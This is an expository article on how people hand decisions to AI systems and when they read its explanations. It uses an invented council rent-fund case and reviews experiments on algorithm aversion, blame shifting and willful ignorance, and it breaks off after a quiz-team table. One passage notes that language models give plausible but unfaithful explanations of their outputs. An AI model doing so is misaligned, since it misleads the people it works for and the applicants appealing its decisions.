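# Handing decisions to AI systems and asking them for explanations

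## What it means to hand a decision to AI or to ask it why

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are now used in many decisions that people once made without them, such as which job applicants to interview and whether a family qualifies for help with the rent. Some return a score or a recommendation. Others are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write new text. Newer systems called agents can also take actions, such as sending a message or making a payment. Anyone who uses an AI system has to choose how much of the decision to hand over and whether to ask for an explanation of the output.

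Psychologists, economists, computer scientists and lawyers all study these two choices but do not share a vocabulary. For example, "delegation" refers to different acts in different papers. An invented case helps to distinguish the terms.

A local council runs a fund for residents who cannot afford an urgent expense. An applicant whose employer has cut her hours asks for £600 towards her rent. Her bank account holds £1,900, but most of that money belongs to her mother. A council officer decides such claims with the help of an AI system, which reads the application form and bank statements and returns "pay" or "refuse". For this applicant it returns "refuse", the officer agrees, and she gets a refusal letter. A manager above the officer is responsible for how the system performs across all claims. The council is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses an AI system and is responsible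 for it.

### Degrees of handing over

The officer could read the system's recommendation as he would a colleague's opinion, then decide for himself. He could have it draft the decision letter, which goes out only after he approves it. He could let it decide and pay, with a day's delay in which he can veto any decision. Or he could let it act alone and hear of a refusal only when somebody complains.

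When the system only drafts, the letter waits until the officer acts, but when he holds a veto, it goes out unless he stops it. Engineers and lawyers call the first arrangement "human-in-the-loop" and the second "human-on-the-loop". *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) explains that a human in the loop validates every output before anything happens, while a human on the loop monitors the system and stops it if necessary.

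Scales of automation are older than chatbots. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts that Sheridan and Verplank drew up ten levels of automation for operating undersea machines remotely, and that the car industry has its own levels for self-driving. For agents, it adopts a five-step scale based on the user's role, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025). Their example is a request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator plans the work and asks the agent for search terms or summaries. A collaborator splits the tasks with the agent. A consultant gives feedback while the agent does the planning and most of the work. An approver hears from the agent only when it needs permission or gets stuck, and an observer watches the agent work.

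Labels do not mean the same thing on every scale, and "consultant" is the most misleading. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares two scales. On one, the AI is the consultant and waits until a human calls on it, while on the other, the user is the consultant and the AI takes the initiative.

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before each step, while a simple one that runs calculations in the background all day, unsupervised, has a lot. So if the council buys a better system, it still has to decide whether the officer should keep approving each letter.

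People treat these degrees differently. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) showed 121 participants how three AI advisers responded to everyday moral dilemmas, then asked which, if any, they would use for new tasks. Participants chose no adviser 12% of the time when the task was to consult one, and 38% of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, so a bad choice had no consequences for participants. But one of the three advisers matched the participant's measured values in both its decisions and its reasons, so people who turned down all three also turned down a like-minded one.

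### Delegation comes before the answer, reliance after it

Delegation means letting an AI system make or carry out a decision that a person could have made, and committing to this before seeing what the system will decide. Reliance means acting on the system's output after seeing it. A claims officer delegates if he lets the system settle every claim under £200, and relies on it if he reads "refuse" on an applicant's file and refuses her claim.

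Two well-known experimental designs fall on either side of this line. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had participants forecast how well business students had done. Before ten paid rounds, each participant had to choose whether their own estimates or a statistical model's would count for all ten, which is delegation. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured reliance instead. Their participants made an estimate, saw some advice and could then revise, and the measure was how far they moved:

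weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses from a photograph that a person weighs 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 153, they have moved 10 of the 20 pounds toward the advice. Their "weight on advice" is therefore one half. It would be zero if they had ignored the advice.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) uses "delegation" differently, to mean accepting an AI's output as it stands, in contrast to consultation, in which the person keeps the final say. By the test of timing, the study measured reliance. The difference matters in practice because an officer who delegates gives up the chance to read the refusal first and notice that something is wrong. Some people may want to give up that chance in order to feel, or be held, less responsible for the outcome.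 Delegating for this reason is called responsibility shifting.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour that an observer can record. One can occur without the other. For example, an officer with sixty claims waiting may follow the system despite distrusting it.

### When reliance goes wrong

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong and the person could have done better. Under-reliance means rejecting or not using the AI when it would have done better than the person. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know what the person thought before seeing the AI's output. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the possibilities as follows, applied here to the officer.

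| Officer's first view | AI recommendation | Officer's final decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps his view | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the AI's | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the AI's | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps his view | Under-reliance |

The table has no row for cases in which the officer and the system agree from the start. Researchers call this decision congruence. It is not evidence of reliance, because an officer who had already decided to refuse would have refused without any AI. A council that counts how often its officers agree with the system is therefore not measuring over-reliance.

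What counts as a mistake is also disputed. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) objects that grading each choice by its outcome rewards luck. The alternative is to grade the strategy, by asking whether the person deferred to whichever could be expected to do better, the human or the AI. An officer who follows a system with a better record than his own and hits one of its errors has over-relied by the first standard but not by the second. Both standards assume that somebody knows the right answer. The experimenter knows it in a laboratory, but the council has only its own rules and perhaps an appeal decision some months later.

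Algorithm aversion is preferring a human decision-maker to an algorithm that performs as well or better. Dietvorst and colleagues illustrate it with a university admissions officer who judges each applicant's file personally instead of using a formula built on the records of past students, even though the formula forecasts better. Algorithm appreciation is giving more weight to advice because it comes from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues tested for it by showing everyone the same advice and changing only its stated source.

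Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are not opposite ends of one scale, because they are tested differently. Tests for aversion look at whether people choose a human over an algorithm that performs better, while tests for appreciation look at whether people give the same advice more weight when they are told it comes from an algorithm. The council officer could show both if he gave the system's advice more weight than the same advice from a colleague but still preferred his own judgement to either. Writers also often use "aversion" too broadly. Logg and colleagues point out that the 2015 paper studied what people do after seeing an algorithm err, but others have cited it as proof of a general dislike of algorithms. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, treats both aversion and appreciation as patterns that depend on context rather than fixed traits,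 and adds that some resistance is a matter of principle. For example, an officer who resists because he believes that people in trouble deserve a decision from a human being is not misjudging how reliable the system is.

### Who wants reasons, and for what

In the council case, the officer is the user who decides with the AI. He wants reasons mainly to check the recommendation, since a bare "refuse" gives him nothing to compare with the file. He also needs reasons to include in the letter he has to write.

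The manager is the overseer, who answers for the system. Human oversight is a person's ability and duty to monitor, question and override an AI system. The manager is seldom concerned with a single claim. She wants to know whether the system repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake, for instance with people who hold money for relatives, and she has to justify its use to auditors and councillors.

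The applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision affects. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three aims an explanation can serve for someone in her position: to understand why the decision came out as it did, to contest it, and to learn what would have to change for a better result next time. Of the three parties, she is the worst placed to get an explanation. The officer may have no incentive to take her side, and organisations sometimes use the opacity of their systems to avoid liability, as *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) points out.

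Researchers have made longer lists of roles. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) lists six, including the people whose personal data was used to train the system. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025), where "XAI" means explainable AI, lists four, including developers. According to *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology*, the field built its methods primarily to help data scientists improve their models, which may be why so many explanations suit neither an officer nor an applicant. Both lists allow one person to hold several roles. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job is both the user and the decision subject, and nobody in particular oversees the advice.

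### Kinds of explanation

One kind of explanation names the factors that counted most towards the decision. For the refused applicant, these might be savings first, then the number of adults in the household. Methods of this type estimate how much each part of the input influenced the output. For text, they often highlight the words that mattered.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the result: "You had £1,900 in savings. With £1,500 or less, the recommendation would have been to pay." Wachter and colleagues, who proposed this form for automated decisions, use the example of a refused loan that would have been offered if the applicant's income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. Ideally, the explanation gives the smallest change that would flip the result, with everything else held constant. It doesn't need to describe how the system works internally, and anyone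 with access to the system can test it by running the altered case. Several counterfactuals may be true of one decision, and their usefulness depends on the purpose. An applicant who wants to try again next month can't use "If you were over 60", though her lawyer might find it very useful. The counterfactual about savings would show this applicant that the council had counted her mother's money as hers.

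The third kind is what researchers call a self-explanation, the reply a chatbot gives when someone asks it why, such as "I recommended refusal because the savings would cover the rent." The fourth is written reasoning, or chain of thought, which a language model writes out before giving its answer: "The applicant needs £600. The account holds £1,900. The fund is for people without other means. Refuse." Both are easy to read and resemble the way a person would explain a decision, so they can seem more revealing than they are.

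*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people or fits how they would reason, and faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for faithfulness, which is that an explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Suppose a model assesses two patients for heart disease who differ only in age, and it gives different answers. A faithful explanation has to mention age, because age made the difference. Language models sometimes give explanations that sound sensible but fail this test.

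A faithful explanation of a bad decision shows what was wrong with it, which is what an applicant needs for an appeal. Some people need faithfulness more than others. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that decision-makers treat a self-explanation as an argument to weigh. This could work for the officer, who has the file and can check whether the argument holds, but it would not work for the applicant. If the recommendation was based on her postcode and the explanation cites savings, she will spend her appeal disproving a reason that played no part.

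### Saying one wants reasons and opening them

Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, studies explanation demand, meaning whether people choose to view an available explanation of an AI system's decision. Her participants see the decision, learn that a fuller explanation is available, and either view it or move on. She studies this choice because saying yes to an explanation in a survey takes no effort, while opening one takes time and attention, and the contents may be unwelcome. She starts from research on people who prefer not to know, such as patients who decline the results of a medical test and investors who check their portfolios less often when the market is down.

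What people say and what they do can differ over delegation too. Surveys that Hüholt cites find that people mostly oppose using AI in personal and morally charged matters. Yet in her own experiments, which had 5,639 participants and a real donation at stake, people were more willing to delegate the decision when offered an AI than when offered another person. The surveys and experiments involved different people and different questions, so they do not show that anyone contradicted themselves, but they do make it risky to predict people's behaviour from their survey answers.

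Explanation avoidance means declining an available explanation because of what it might reveal or require. Suppose the officer's screen has a link marked "show reasons" next to the word "refuse". If he clicks it, he may find out about the savings, and then he has to ring the applicant and reopen a claim he thought was finished. If he doesn't click for that reason, he is avoiding the explanation. But he may also not click because he has already read the bank statements or because his working day is nearly over, and the council's log of clicks will look the same in each case.

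## Theory: when delegating and asking for reasons pays

The simplest reason to hand over a decision is that the other party is more likely to get it right. How much this helps depends on which decisions are handed over. Suppose half of the council officer's claims are easy and half are hard. He gets 95% of the easy ones right and 45% of the hard ones, while the AI system gets 80% of each right.

| Who decides | Calculation | Correct decisions |
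|---|---|---|
| The officer decides everything | (95 + 45) ÷ 2 | 70% |
| The AI decides everything | (80 + 80) ÷ 2 | 80% |
| The AI decides a random half | (70 + 80) ÷ 2 | 75% |
| The officer decides the easy claims, the AI the hard ones | (95 + 80) ÷ 2 | 87.5% |

The last arrangement beats the AI alone only because the officer recognises the claims he is good at and keeps them. If he instead keeps all the hard claims and hands over all the easy ones, the result is 62.5%. If he sorts a share *q* of each kind correctly, the result is 62.5 + 25*q*, which matches the AI's 80% when *q* is 0.7. So an officer who sorts six claims in ten correctly does better than chance, but he should still hand over everything.

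Knowing which claims one gets wrong is a different skill from deciding them, and Fügener and colleagues have tested experimentally whether people have it. The calculation predicts that people who choose what to delegate will outperform the AI alone only if they are more confident when they are more likely to be right. Telling them the AI's overall accuracy should not be enough.

### Why the most accurate AI can be the wrong one to delegate to

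The officer isn't told which claims are easy or hard. He sees certain facts, such as the type of claim, and has to treat claims alike if they look alike to him. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) call each group of cases that a person cannot tell apart a "category". In their model, the person and the machine see different features of each case. The person compares her own average performance in the category with the machine's, and either acts herself or delegates.

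Their worked example has four categories on each side. Applied to a council, each number is the right award, in pounds, for topping up an energy meter. The officer sees only the claim's row, and the AI sees only its column. All cells are equally common, and the loss is the squared difference between the actual award and the right one.

| Claim type (seen by the officer) | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Officer's loss | General AI's loss | Specialised AI's loss |
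|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 272 | 78 | 14.2 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 590 | 1,049 |
| D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |

The officer's best award is the average of the row, which is £12 for types A, B and D and £40 for type C. The general AI awards the average of each column, which is £14, £12, £40 and £10. The officer does better on type C, so he keeps those claims and hands the rest to the AI. Their joint loss, averaged over the four types, is 54.5.

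But the general AI now never decides a type C claim, and the £40 awards in that row still inflate its averages. If the designer leaves row C out, the resulting specialised AI awards £5.33, £2.67, £40 and nothing, and the joint loss drops to 5.3. Working alone, the specialised AI would have an average loss of 268, against 202 for the general AI, because it gets type C badly wrong. A council that compared the two systems on all claims would therefore buy the general AI, even though the specialised one gives a lower joint loss.

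Greenwood and colleagues prove that the gap between the two designs can grow without limit. In one of their examples, people use a flight-booking agent for holidays but never for business trips. Its designer should drop business travel from the training data, even though this makes the agent worse at it. Finding the best design is computationally hard in general. A designer can instead release a general AI, see where people use it, retune it for those cases and repeat. This process always settles on a design, sometimes one quite unlike the best, but in simulations it often came close. A company that wants as much use as possible may choose yet another design, and Greenwood and colleagues show that this can be arbitrarily worse for the user.

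The theory predicts that people will delegate by the visible type of case, so they will hand over some cases they should have kept and keep others they should have handed over. It also predicts that an AI with lower overall accuracy can produce better joint results. Both predictions make the demanding assumption that the person knows who does better on each type. Greenwood and colleagues suggest that people learn this from experience, but a council officer may wait months before learning from an appeal that a refusal was wrong.

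### The wish to decide for oneself

So far the officer has cared only about results. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tested whether people accept a worse result to keep the right to decide. In their experiment, a "principal" held the right to choose a project and how much effort to put into it. More effort raised the chance of success. She could keep this right or pass it to another participant, the "agent".

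The experimenters did not ask her for a yes or no. They asked how much effort the agent would have to promise before she let go. At exactly that level, keeping the decision and delegating it should be worth the same to her, and each amounts to a gamble with known odds and prizes. Later, without mentioning the project, the experimenters had her put a price on both gambles as plain lotteries. If she values deciding for its own sake, then:

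value of the gamble when she decides + value of deciding = value of the gamble when the agent decides

On average, principals valued the agent's gambles 16.7% more highly than their own, which means they had been giving up that much to stay in charge. Risk aversion cannot explain the gap, because it affects how they value both gambles. Pessimism about the agent cannot explain it either, because the method does not depend on what principals expected the agent to do. The gap appeared in all ten versions of the game. It was larger when the stakes were higher and, more surprisingly, when the agent's interests were closer to the principal's.

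Suppose the officer wants the same premium. He would hand over a claim to an AI that is right 80% of the time only if his own chance of being right were below about 69%. If he had to decide either every claim or none, he would decide them all, since 80% is only 14% better than his own 70%. He would also refuse to delegate to an equally accurate colleague, so his choice would not be algorithm aversion, though it would look like it. To distinguish algorithm aversion from a general reluctance to delegate, an experiment has to offer some participants a human delegate with the same record as the AI.

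*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) compared three possible motives for valuing control among participants in France and Japan: independence from others, power, and self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect. If the same holds for AI, people should find it no easier to delegate to a machine than to another person, because either way they are not making the decision themselves.

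### Passing on the blame

Other motives lead people to delegate even when the delegate is no better at making the decision than they are. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in groups of four. One of them, the "dictator", could divide 20 points fairly, giving each player 5, or unfairly, giving himself and a second player 9 each and the two receivers 1 each. He could also leave the choice to the second player, who had the same interests and no special knowledge. One of the receivers could then pay a point to take away up to seven points from other players.

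When the dictator chose the unfair split himself, receivers took 4.27 points from him on average. When he delegated and the second player chose the unfair split, they took 1.31 points from the dictator and 3.96 from the second player. Many dictators seem to have expected this: 17% delegated when the receivers had no power to punish, and 56% when they did. Delegating also earned dictators the most, an expected 5.93 points, against 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. In other groups, which played ten rounds, receivers did not learn to blame the dictator more, and delegation rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second.

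Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility to explain whom receivers punish. It measures how much each player's move raised the probability of the unfair split. Suppose receivers correctly guess how players behave: 17% of dictators choose the unfair split themselves, 56% delegate, and 40% of the second players who get the choice are unfair. Before anyone moves, the chance of an unfair split is therefore 17% + (56% × 40%), or about 39%. Delegating raises it to 40%, and the second player's unfair choice raises it to 100%. A dictator who delegates therefore accounts for about 1 of those 61 percentage points.

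This measure predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions. Receivers still punished the dictator, who could have guaranteed a fair split, more than it predicts. He received about a quarter of the two players' total punishment.

An AI system is neither a person who could have refused nor pure chance, so it is unclear how much delegating to one reduces the delegator's blame. In another version of the experiment, the dictator could delegate only to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of producing the unfair split. Receivers took 2.98 points from dictators whose die came up unfair and 4.64 from those who chose unfairly themselves. Delegating to the die therefore reduced punishment by about a third, compared with more than two-thirds for delegating to a person.

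If people delegate to AI to shift responsibility, they should delegate more when a decision can hurt someone and others can hold them to account. They should also prefer the delegate that takes more of the blame, even if it is no more accurate. Bartling and Fischbacher measured only blame from others, but someone who delegates to feel less responsible should do so even when nobody is watching.

### Keeping the decision but not the facts

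A person can also keep a decision but avoid learning how it affects others. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) let participants choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. The choice also determined whether another person got $1 or $5, but participants could see which option was better for that person only by clicking a button. Clicking was free, but 44% chose without clicking. "Moral wiggle room" is the excuse this gives someone who takes the $6, who can tell himself and others that he didn't know it would leave the other person with less.

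Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, pooled 14 studies that used this game and found that 45% of 3,332 participants stayed ignorant, with rates in individual studies ranging from 16% to 73%. In a larger meta-analysis, *Ignorance by choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) put the figure at 40%. They also found that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they were given it. So some people who would be generous if they knew the consequences act selfishly when they can avoid learning them.

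Some participants who fail to click may just be inattentive rather than looking for an excuse, and Grossman and Hua think this could account for a sizable part of the ignorance. Fewer people stay ignorant when the screen makes them choose whether to look, and fewer still when it shows the information unless they decline it. But once ignorance no longer excuses a selfish choice, participants readily click to see the information, even when the default is not to see it, which is hard to explain by inattention.

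Moral wiggle room predicts that the officer will open fewer explanations when a refusal would shorten his queue and an explanation might show that the refusal harms someone in need. It predicts no such drop when only his own accuracy is at stake. Chan's experiments with loan decisions test a similar prediction.

### What an explanation is worth

Leaving an explanation unread can also be perfectly sensible, because reading takes time. Suppose the officer reads only to catch mistakes. Reading pays if:

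error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of reading

Suppose a wrong decision costs £100, reading the explanation reveals half of the errors, and reading takes £5 worth of the officer's time. If the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, reading is worth 0.20 × 0.5 × £100 = £10 per claim, so he should read. If it is wrong in 4%, reading is worth only £2, so he shouldn't. Reading breaks even at an error rate of 10%.

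Because of this threshold, a more accurate AI can leave more mistakes uncorrected. For example, one system might be wrong about 12% of 1,000 claims and another about 9%.

| | AI wrong in 12% of cases | AI wrong in 9% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Value of reading, per claim | £6 | £4.50 |
| Does the officer read? | Yes | No |
| Errors made by the AI | 120 | 90 |
| Errors that remain | 60 | 90 |
| Cost of remaining errors | £6,000 | £9,000 |
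| Cost of reading | £5,000 | £0 |
| Total cost | £11,000 | £9,000 |

The better system costs less overall, but 30 more claimants get a wrong decision. The officer skips the explanations because reading them all would cost £5,000 and prevent only £4,500 of losses, not out of laziness or gullibility. A manager who wants those errors caught has to make reading cheaper, make explanations better at exposing mistakes, or require the officer to read them even though doing so loses money.

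Whether reading is worthwhile also depends on who bears the loss. A wrong refusal may cost the applicant £100 but the officer only £20, in the trouble that comes with a complaint. Reading is then worthwhile for him only if the AI is wrong more than half the time. When a mistake would cost £500, reading is worth £10 even at an error rate of 4%. A sensible officer would therefore read only on large claims and on types of claim where he has seen the system fail. He can do this only if he can recognise those claims, which is the sorting problem again.

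Reading an explanation can also lead the officer to overturn some correct recommendations, a loss the formula leaves out. At an error rate of 20%, overturning 7% of the correct recommendations would cost £5.60 per claim and cut the value of reading from £10 to £4.40, below its cost. An unfaithful explanation is likely to both reduce the benefit and increase this loss, because it can make a mistake look reasonable and give the officer a bad reason to doubt a sound decision.

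If people weigh the benefit of an explanation against the effort of getting it, they should read more when errors are frequent or expensive and less when reading takes longer. Both predictions are easy to test. Experiments on moral wiggle room have already found that the price of information matters, and Grossman and Hua report that people avoid it less when it is cheaper. Making reasons quicker to open should therefore lead more people to read them, whether they now skip them to save time or to keep an excuse.

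### Wanting to know, and not wanting to

Information can matter to people even when they can do nothing with it. In a 2017 review, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein treat information avoidance as a choice people make even when the information is free. Sharot and Sunstein (2020) propose that people weigh how useful information will be, how it will make them feel, and how much it will help them understand the world. Irlenbusch, citing Svirsky, gives an example from data privacy, where people may avoid learning what happens to their data when knowing would be uncomfortable or force a hard choice.

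The officer's feelings can change his decision in either direction. At a 4% error rate, reading the explanation costs £3 more than it saves, so he will read it if satisfying his curiosity is worth more than £3 to him. At 20%, reading saves £5 more than it costs, but he still won't read if avoiding the discomfort he expects is worth more than £5 to him. A click on "show reasons" therefore doesn't prove that someone is checking the AI's work. Experimenters need to measure curiosity and discomfort separately, or vary them while keeping the explanation equally useful.

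The theories differ most clearly on cases where the AI contradicts the person. Suppose the officer forms his own view first and is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When the two agree, the AI is wrong in 9.7% of cases, and reading the explanation is worth £4.84, just under its cost. When they disagree, the AI is wrong in 37% of cases, and reading is worth about £18. An officer who wants to be right should therefore open the explanation mainly when the AI contradicts him.

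Hüholt distinguishes this accuracy motivation from defence motivation, the wish to protect an attitude one already holds. If an AI disagrees with a person who wants to defend a view, its explanation is an argument against that view. The person therefore has the most reason not to open the explanation when reading it would be most useful.

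## Experiments on delegating tasks that have a right answer

When a task has a right answer, researchers can check whether a person was wise to delegate it. They compare how often the person, the AI system and the two together get it right. In most of these experiments, participants make forecasts, answer quizzes or sort pictures, and earn small sums for correct answers.

### Aversion, appreciation and what came after

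The modern debate began with the finding that people abandon algorithms that make mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues let participants tie their pay to the forecasts of either an algorithm or a human. Participants who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were less confident in it and chose it less often, even if they had just seen it outperform the human. The researchers also found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing the same mistake. Since every forecasting algorithm makes mistakes, seeing even a good one at work could make people less willing to use it.

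Four years later, Logg and colleagues reported six experiments that suggested the opposite. Participants gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, although they knew nothing about how the algorithm worked. But they gave too little weight to advice from either source. Someone who moves 40% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate and 30% of the way towards a person's shows algorithm appreciation, but she may still be giving both estimates less weight than she should.

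Much of the conflict between Dietvorst's and Logg's results comes from differences in their experiments. Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make errors and were delegating the decision to it, while Logg's generally had no record of its errors and made the final decision themselves.

Irlenbusch describes several later experiments on whether the reaction to errors lasts. Filiz and colleagues (2021) found that aversion shrank in forecasting tasks as participants got feedback and learned how they compared with the algorithm. Germann and Merkle (2023) found no general aversion among people choosing whether a human or an algorithm should invest for them. They cared more about returns than about which of the two had earned them, though they had trouble telling skill from luck. In Ortner's rock-paper-scissors study, players often underused an algorithm's advice, particularly after early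 errors, but came to rely on it more if its early predictions were right.

The 2015 effect seems to be real, but it can fade if people keep getting feedback. The council officer may see one absurd recommendation in his first week and then hear about results only through the occasional appeal, in which case his aversion is unlikely to fade.

### People who do not know what they do not know

Someone with no aversion to algorithms can still delegate badly. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), Fügener, Grahl and colleagues attribute this to poor "metaknowledge", or knowledge of what one knows. In the working-paper version, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), 449 online participants worked through 100 photographs, choosing one of ten labels for each and earning five cents per correct answer. One group knew an AI's overall accuracy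 and could hand it any photograph without seeing its answer. The researchers also calculated what would have happened if the AI had handed its uncertain cases to people.

| Who classified the photographs | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| The AI alone | 77.0% |
| The AI, delegating to people | 87.0% |
| Best possible division between people and the AI | 89.9% |

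The gap between people alone and people who could delegate was not statistically significant. The delegators would have scored higher, at 77%, if they had handed over everything.

The AI gave each of its answers a score, which was on average close to the answer's real chance of being right. It delegated any photograph whose score fell below 71.7%, the average human accuracy. Only three of the 146 people paired with it made the combined result worse than the AI's alone. But the researchers calculated these results afterwards, using answers from people who had classified all 100 photographs. Nobody actually received photographs from the AI, and doing so might have changed how hard they worked.

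Human delegators chose well among the easier photographs, handing over the more difficult ones more often. Among photographs that fewer than 70% of people could classify, where choosing well mattered most, their delegation was unrelated to difficulty.

A second experiment, with 453 participants, tested whether people lacked a good strategy for delegating or were unwilling to delegate. Everyone rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. The researchers advised one group to delegate any photograph rated below 4. For another group, the computer delegated those photographs automatically. Both groups delegated far more than a group left to decide freely, but their accuracy rose only slightly. The increase was 1.9 percentage points with advice, which was not significant, and 2.7 points with automatic delegation, which was barely significant. Neither group did significantly better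 than the AI alone.

People were right more often when they were more certain. Among those who decided freely, the answers they kept were right 43% of the time at the lowest certainty and 87% at the highest. But a rule based on certainty never sends the AI the 13% of their most certain answers that were wrong. Keeping a photograph also helps only if the person does better than the AI on it, and many photographs that people find easy may be easy for the AI too.

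In *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019), feedback on what participants had got right and wrong raised neither delegation nor accuracy. Irlenbusch summarises a study by Dargnies and colleagues (2026) in which managers who overrated their own hiring skill did delegate more to an algorithm after feedback on their errors. These results may differ because feedback can teach people that they are worse than the AI overall, which is enough to justify delegating everything, but learning which cases to keep is harder.

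### Reluctance to delegate to anyone

Some people avoid delegating decisions because they want to make them themselves. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A small adjustment does little to improve accuracy, but it gives the person some control over the result.

*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, that tested whether this reluctance is about algorithms at all. Each participant stated how willing they were to delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. Comparing the same person's two answers removes differences between people, such as how trusting they are in general.

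Participants delegated too little to both the AI and the human agent, even after learning that both performed better than they did. They were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that people mainly want to keep the decision for themselves, so building trust in AI may do little to change their behaviour. In earlier work by the same pair, which Irlenbusch cites, performance feedback increased reliance on AI but rarely removed the wish for control.

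This fits Bartling, Fehr and Herz's finding that people place extra value on deciding for themselves rather than letting another person decide. But a wish for control does not explain why participants preferred the AI to the human. Perhaps they thought the AI was more accurate, or minded deferring to a machine less than deferring to another person.

People who want control will also give it up if the benefits are large enough. Schaap found this in a conjoint-choice experiment, in which participants choose between options that differ in several ways at once. The balance they struck between control and benefits depended on the context.

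### Beliefs that carry over from one task to the next

Biswas and colleagues tested whether people judge an AI assistant's ability at each task separately. Their 240 participants did ten rounds of each of three tasks with the same simulated assistant. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 30% for spotting grammar errors, 60% for planning a day's travel and 90% for answering questions about pictures. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They saw the AI's answer only after choosing, so the experiment measured delegation rather than reliance.

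Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy had the strongest influence on delegation. By the study's estimates, a 10-point increase in believed accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 100, raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, while a 10-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%.

Participants adjusted these beliefs in the right direction after each success or failure, but only about half as far as probability theory would require. Where the evidence justified raising a belief from 50% to 60%, they typically raised it to about 55%. Their beliefs also partly carried over to the next task, even though the tasks were unrelated. Two people who finished one task 60 points apart in their opinion of the AI would start the next about 18 points apart. Once the researchers took these beliefs into account, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task made no further difference.

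An officer impressed by a system's letters may therefore expect too much of its judgement on claims. The slow updating does not necessarily contradict Dietvorst, whose participants quickly lost faith in algorithms. Biswas and colleagues included no human assistant, so they could not test whether people forgive a person's errors more easily. Their grammar task was also artificial, since each sentence was either correct or incorrect and an AI that is right 30% of the time does worse than a coin toss.

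### Quiz experts with AI teammates

Fügener's participants were ordinary people labelling photographs, whereas Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied experts in a game they already loved in *AI, Take the Wheel*. They ran 24 quiz matches with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents, and recorded 387 decisions about delegating and 1,440 about whether to adopt an AI's answer. Few studies record both kinds of decision from the same people.

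In the buzzer round, teams could delegate answering to AI teammates. A moderator read out clues, from hard to easy, and any player, human or AI, could interrupt with an answer. A team that interrupted with a wrong answer lost five points and could not answer that question again. Before each new question, a team could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game. After a clue about "a large-headed man with a multi-colored top hat", one AI answered Willy Wonka with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and its team muted it immediately.

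Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active, and these teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. The ninth, a strong team, muted too much. The teams' timing was poor, with 9% of mutes coming at the best moment, 73% late and 18% early. The early mutes were further off, coming almost ten questions too soon on average. These figures are estimates, since nobody can know whether a human would have got a question right if the AI had stayed silent.

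The bonus round measured teams' reliance on AI answers. Each team agreed on its own answer, saw two AI answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

| Bonus round answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| The team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of its two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| Whichever of the two AIs was right, if either was | 77.6% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

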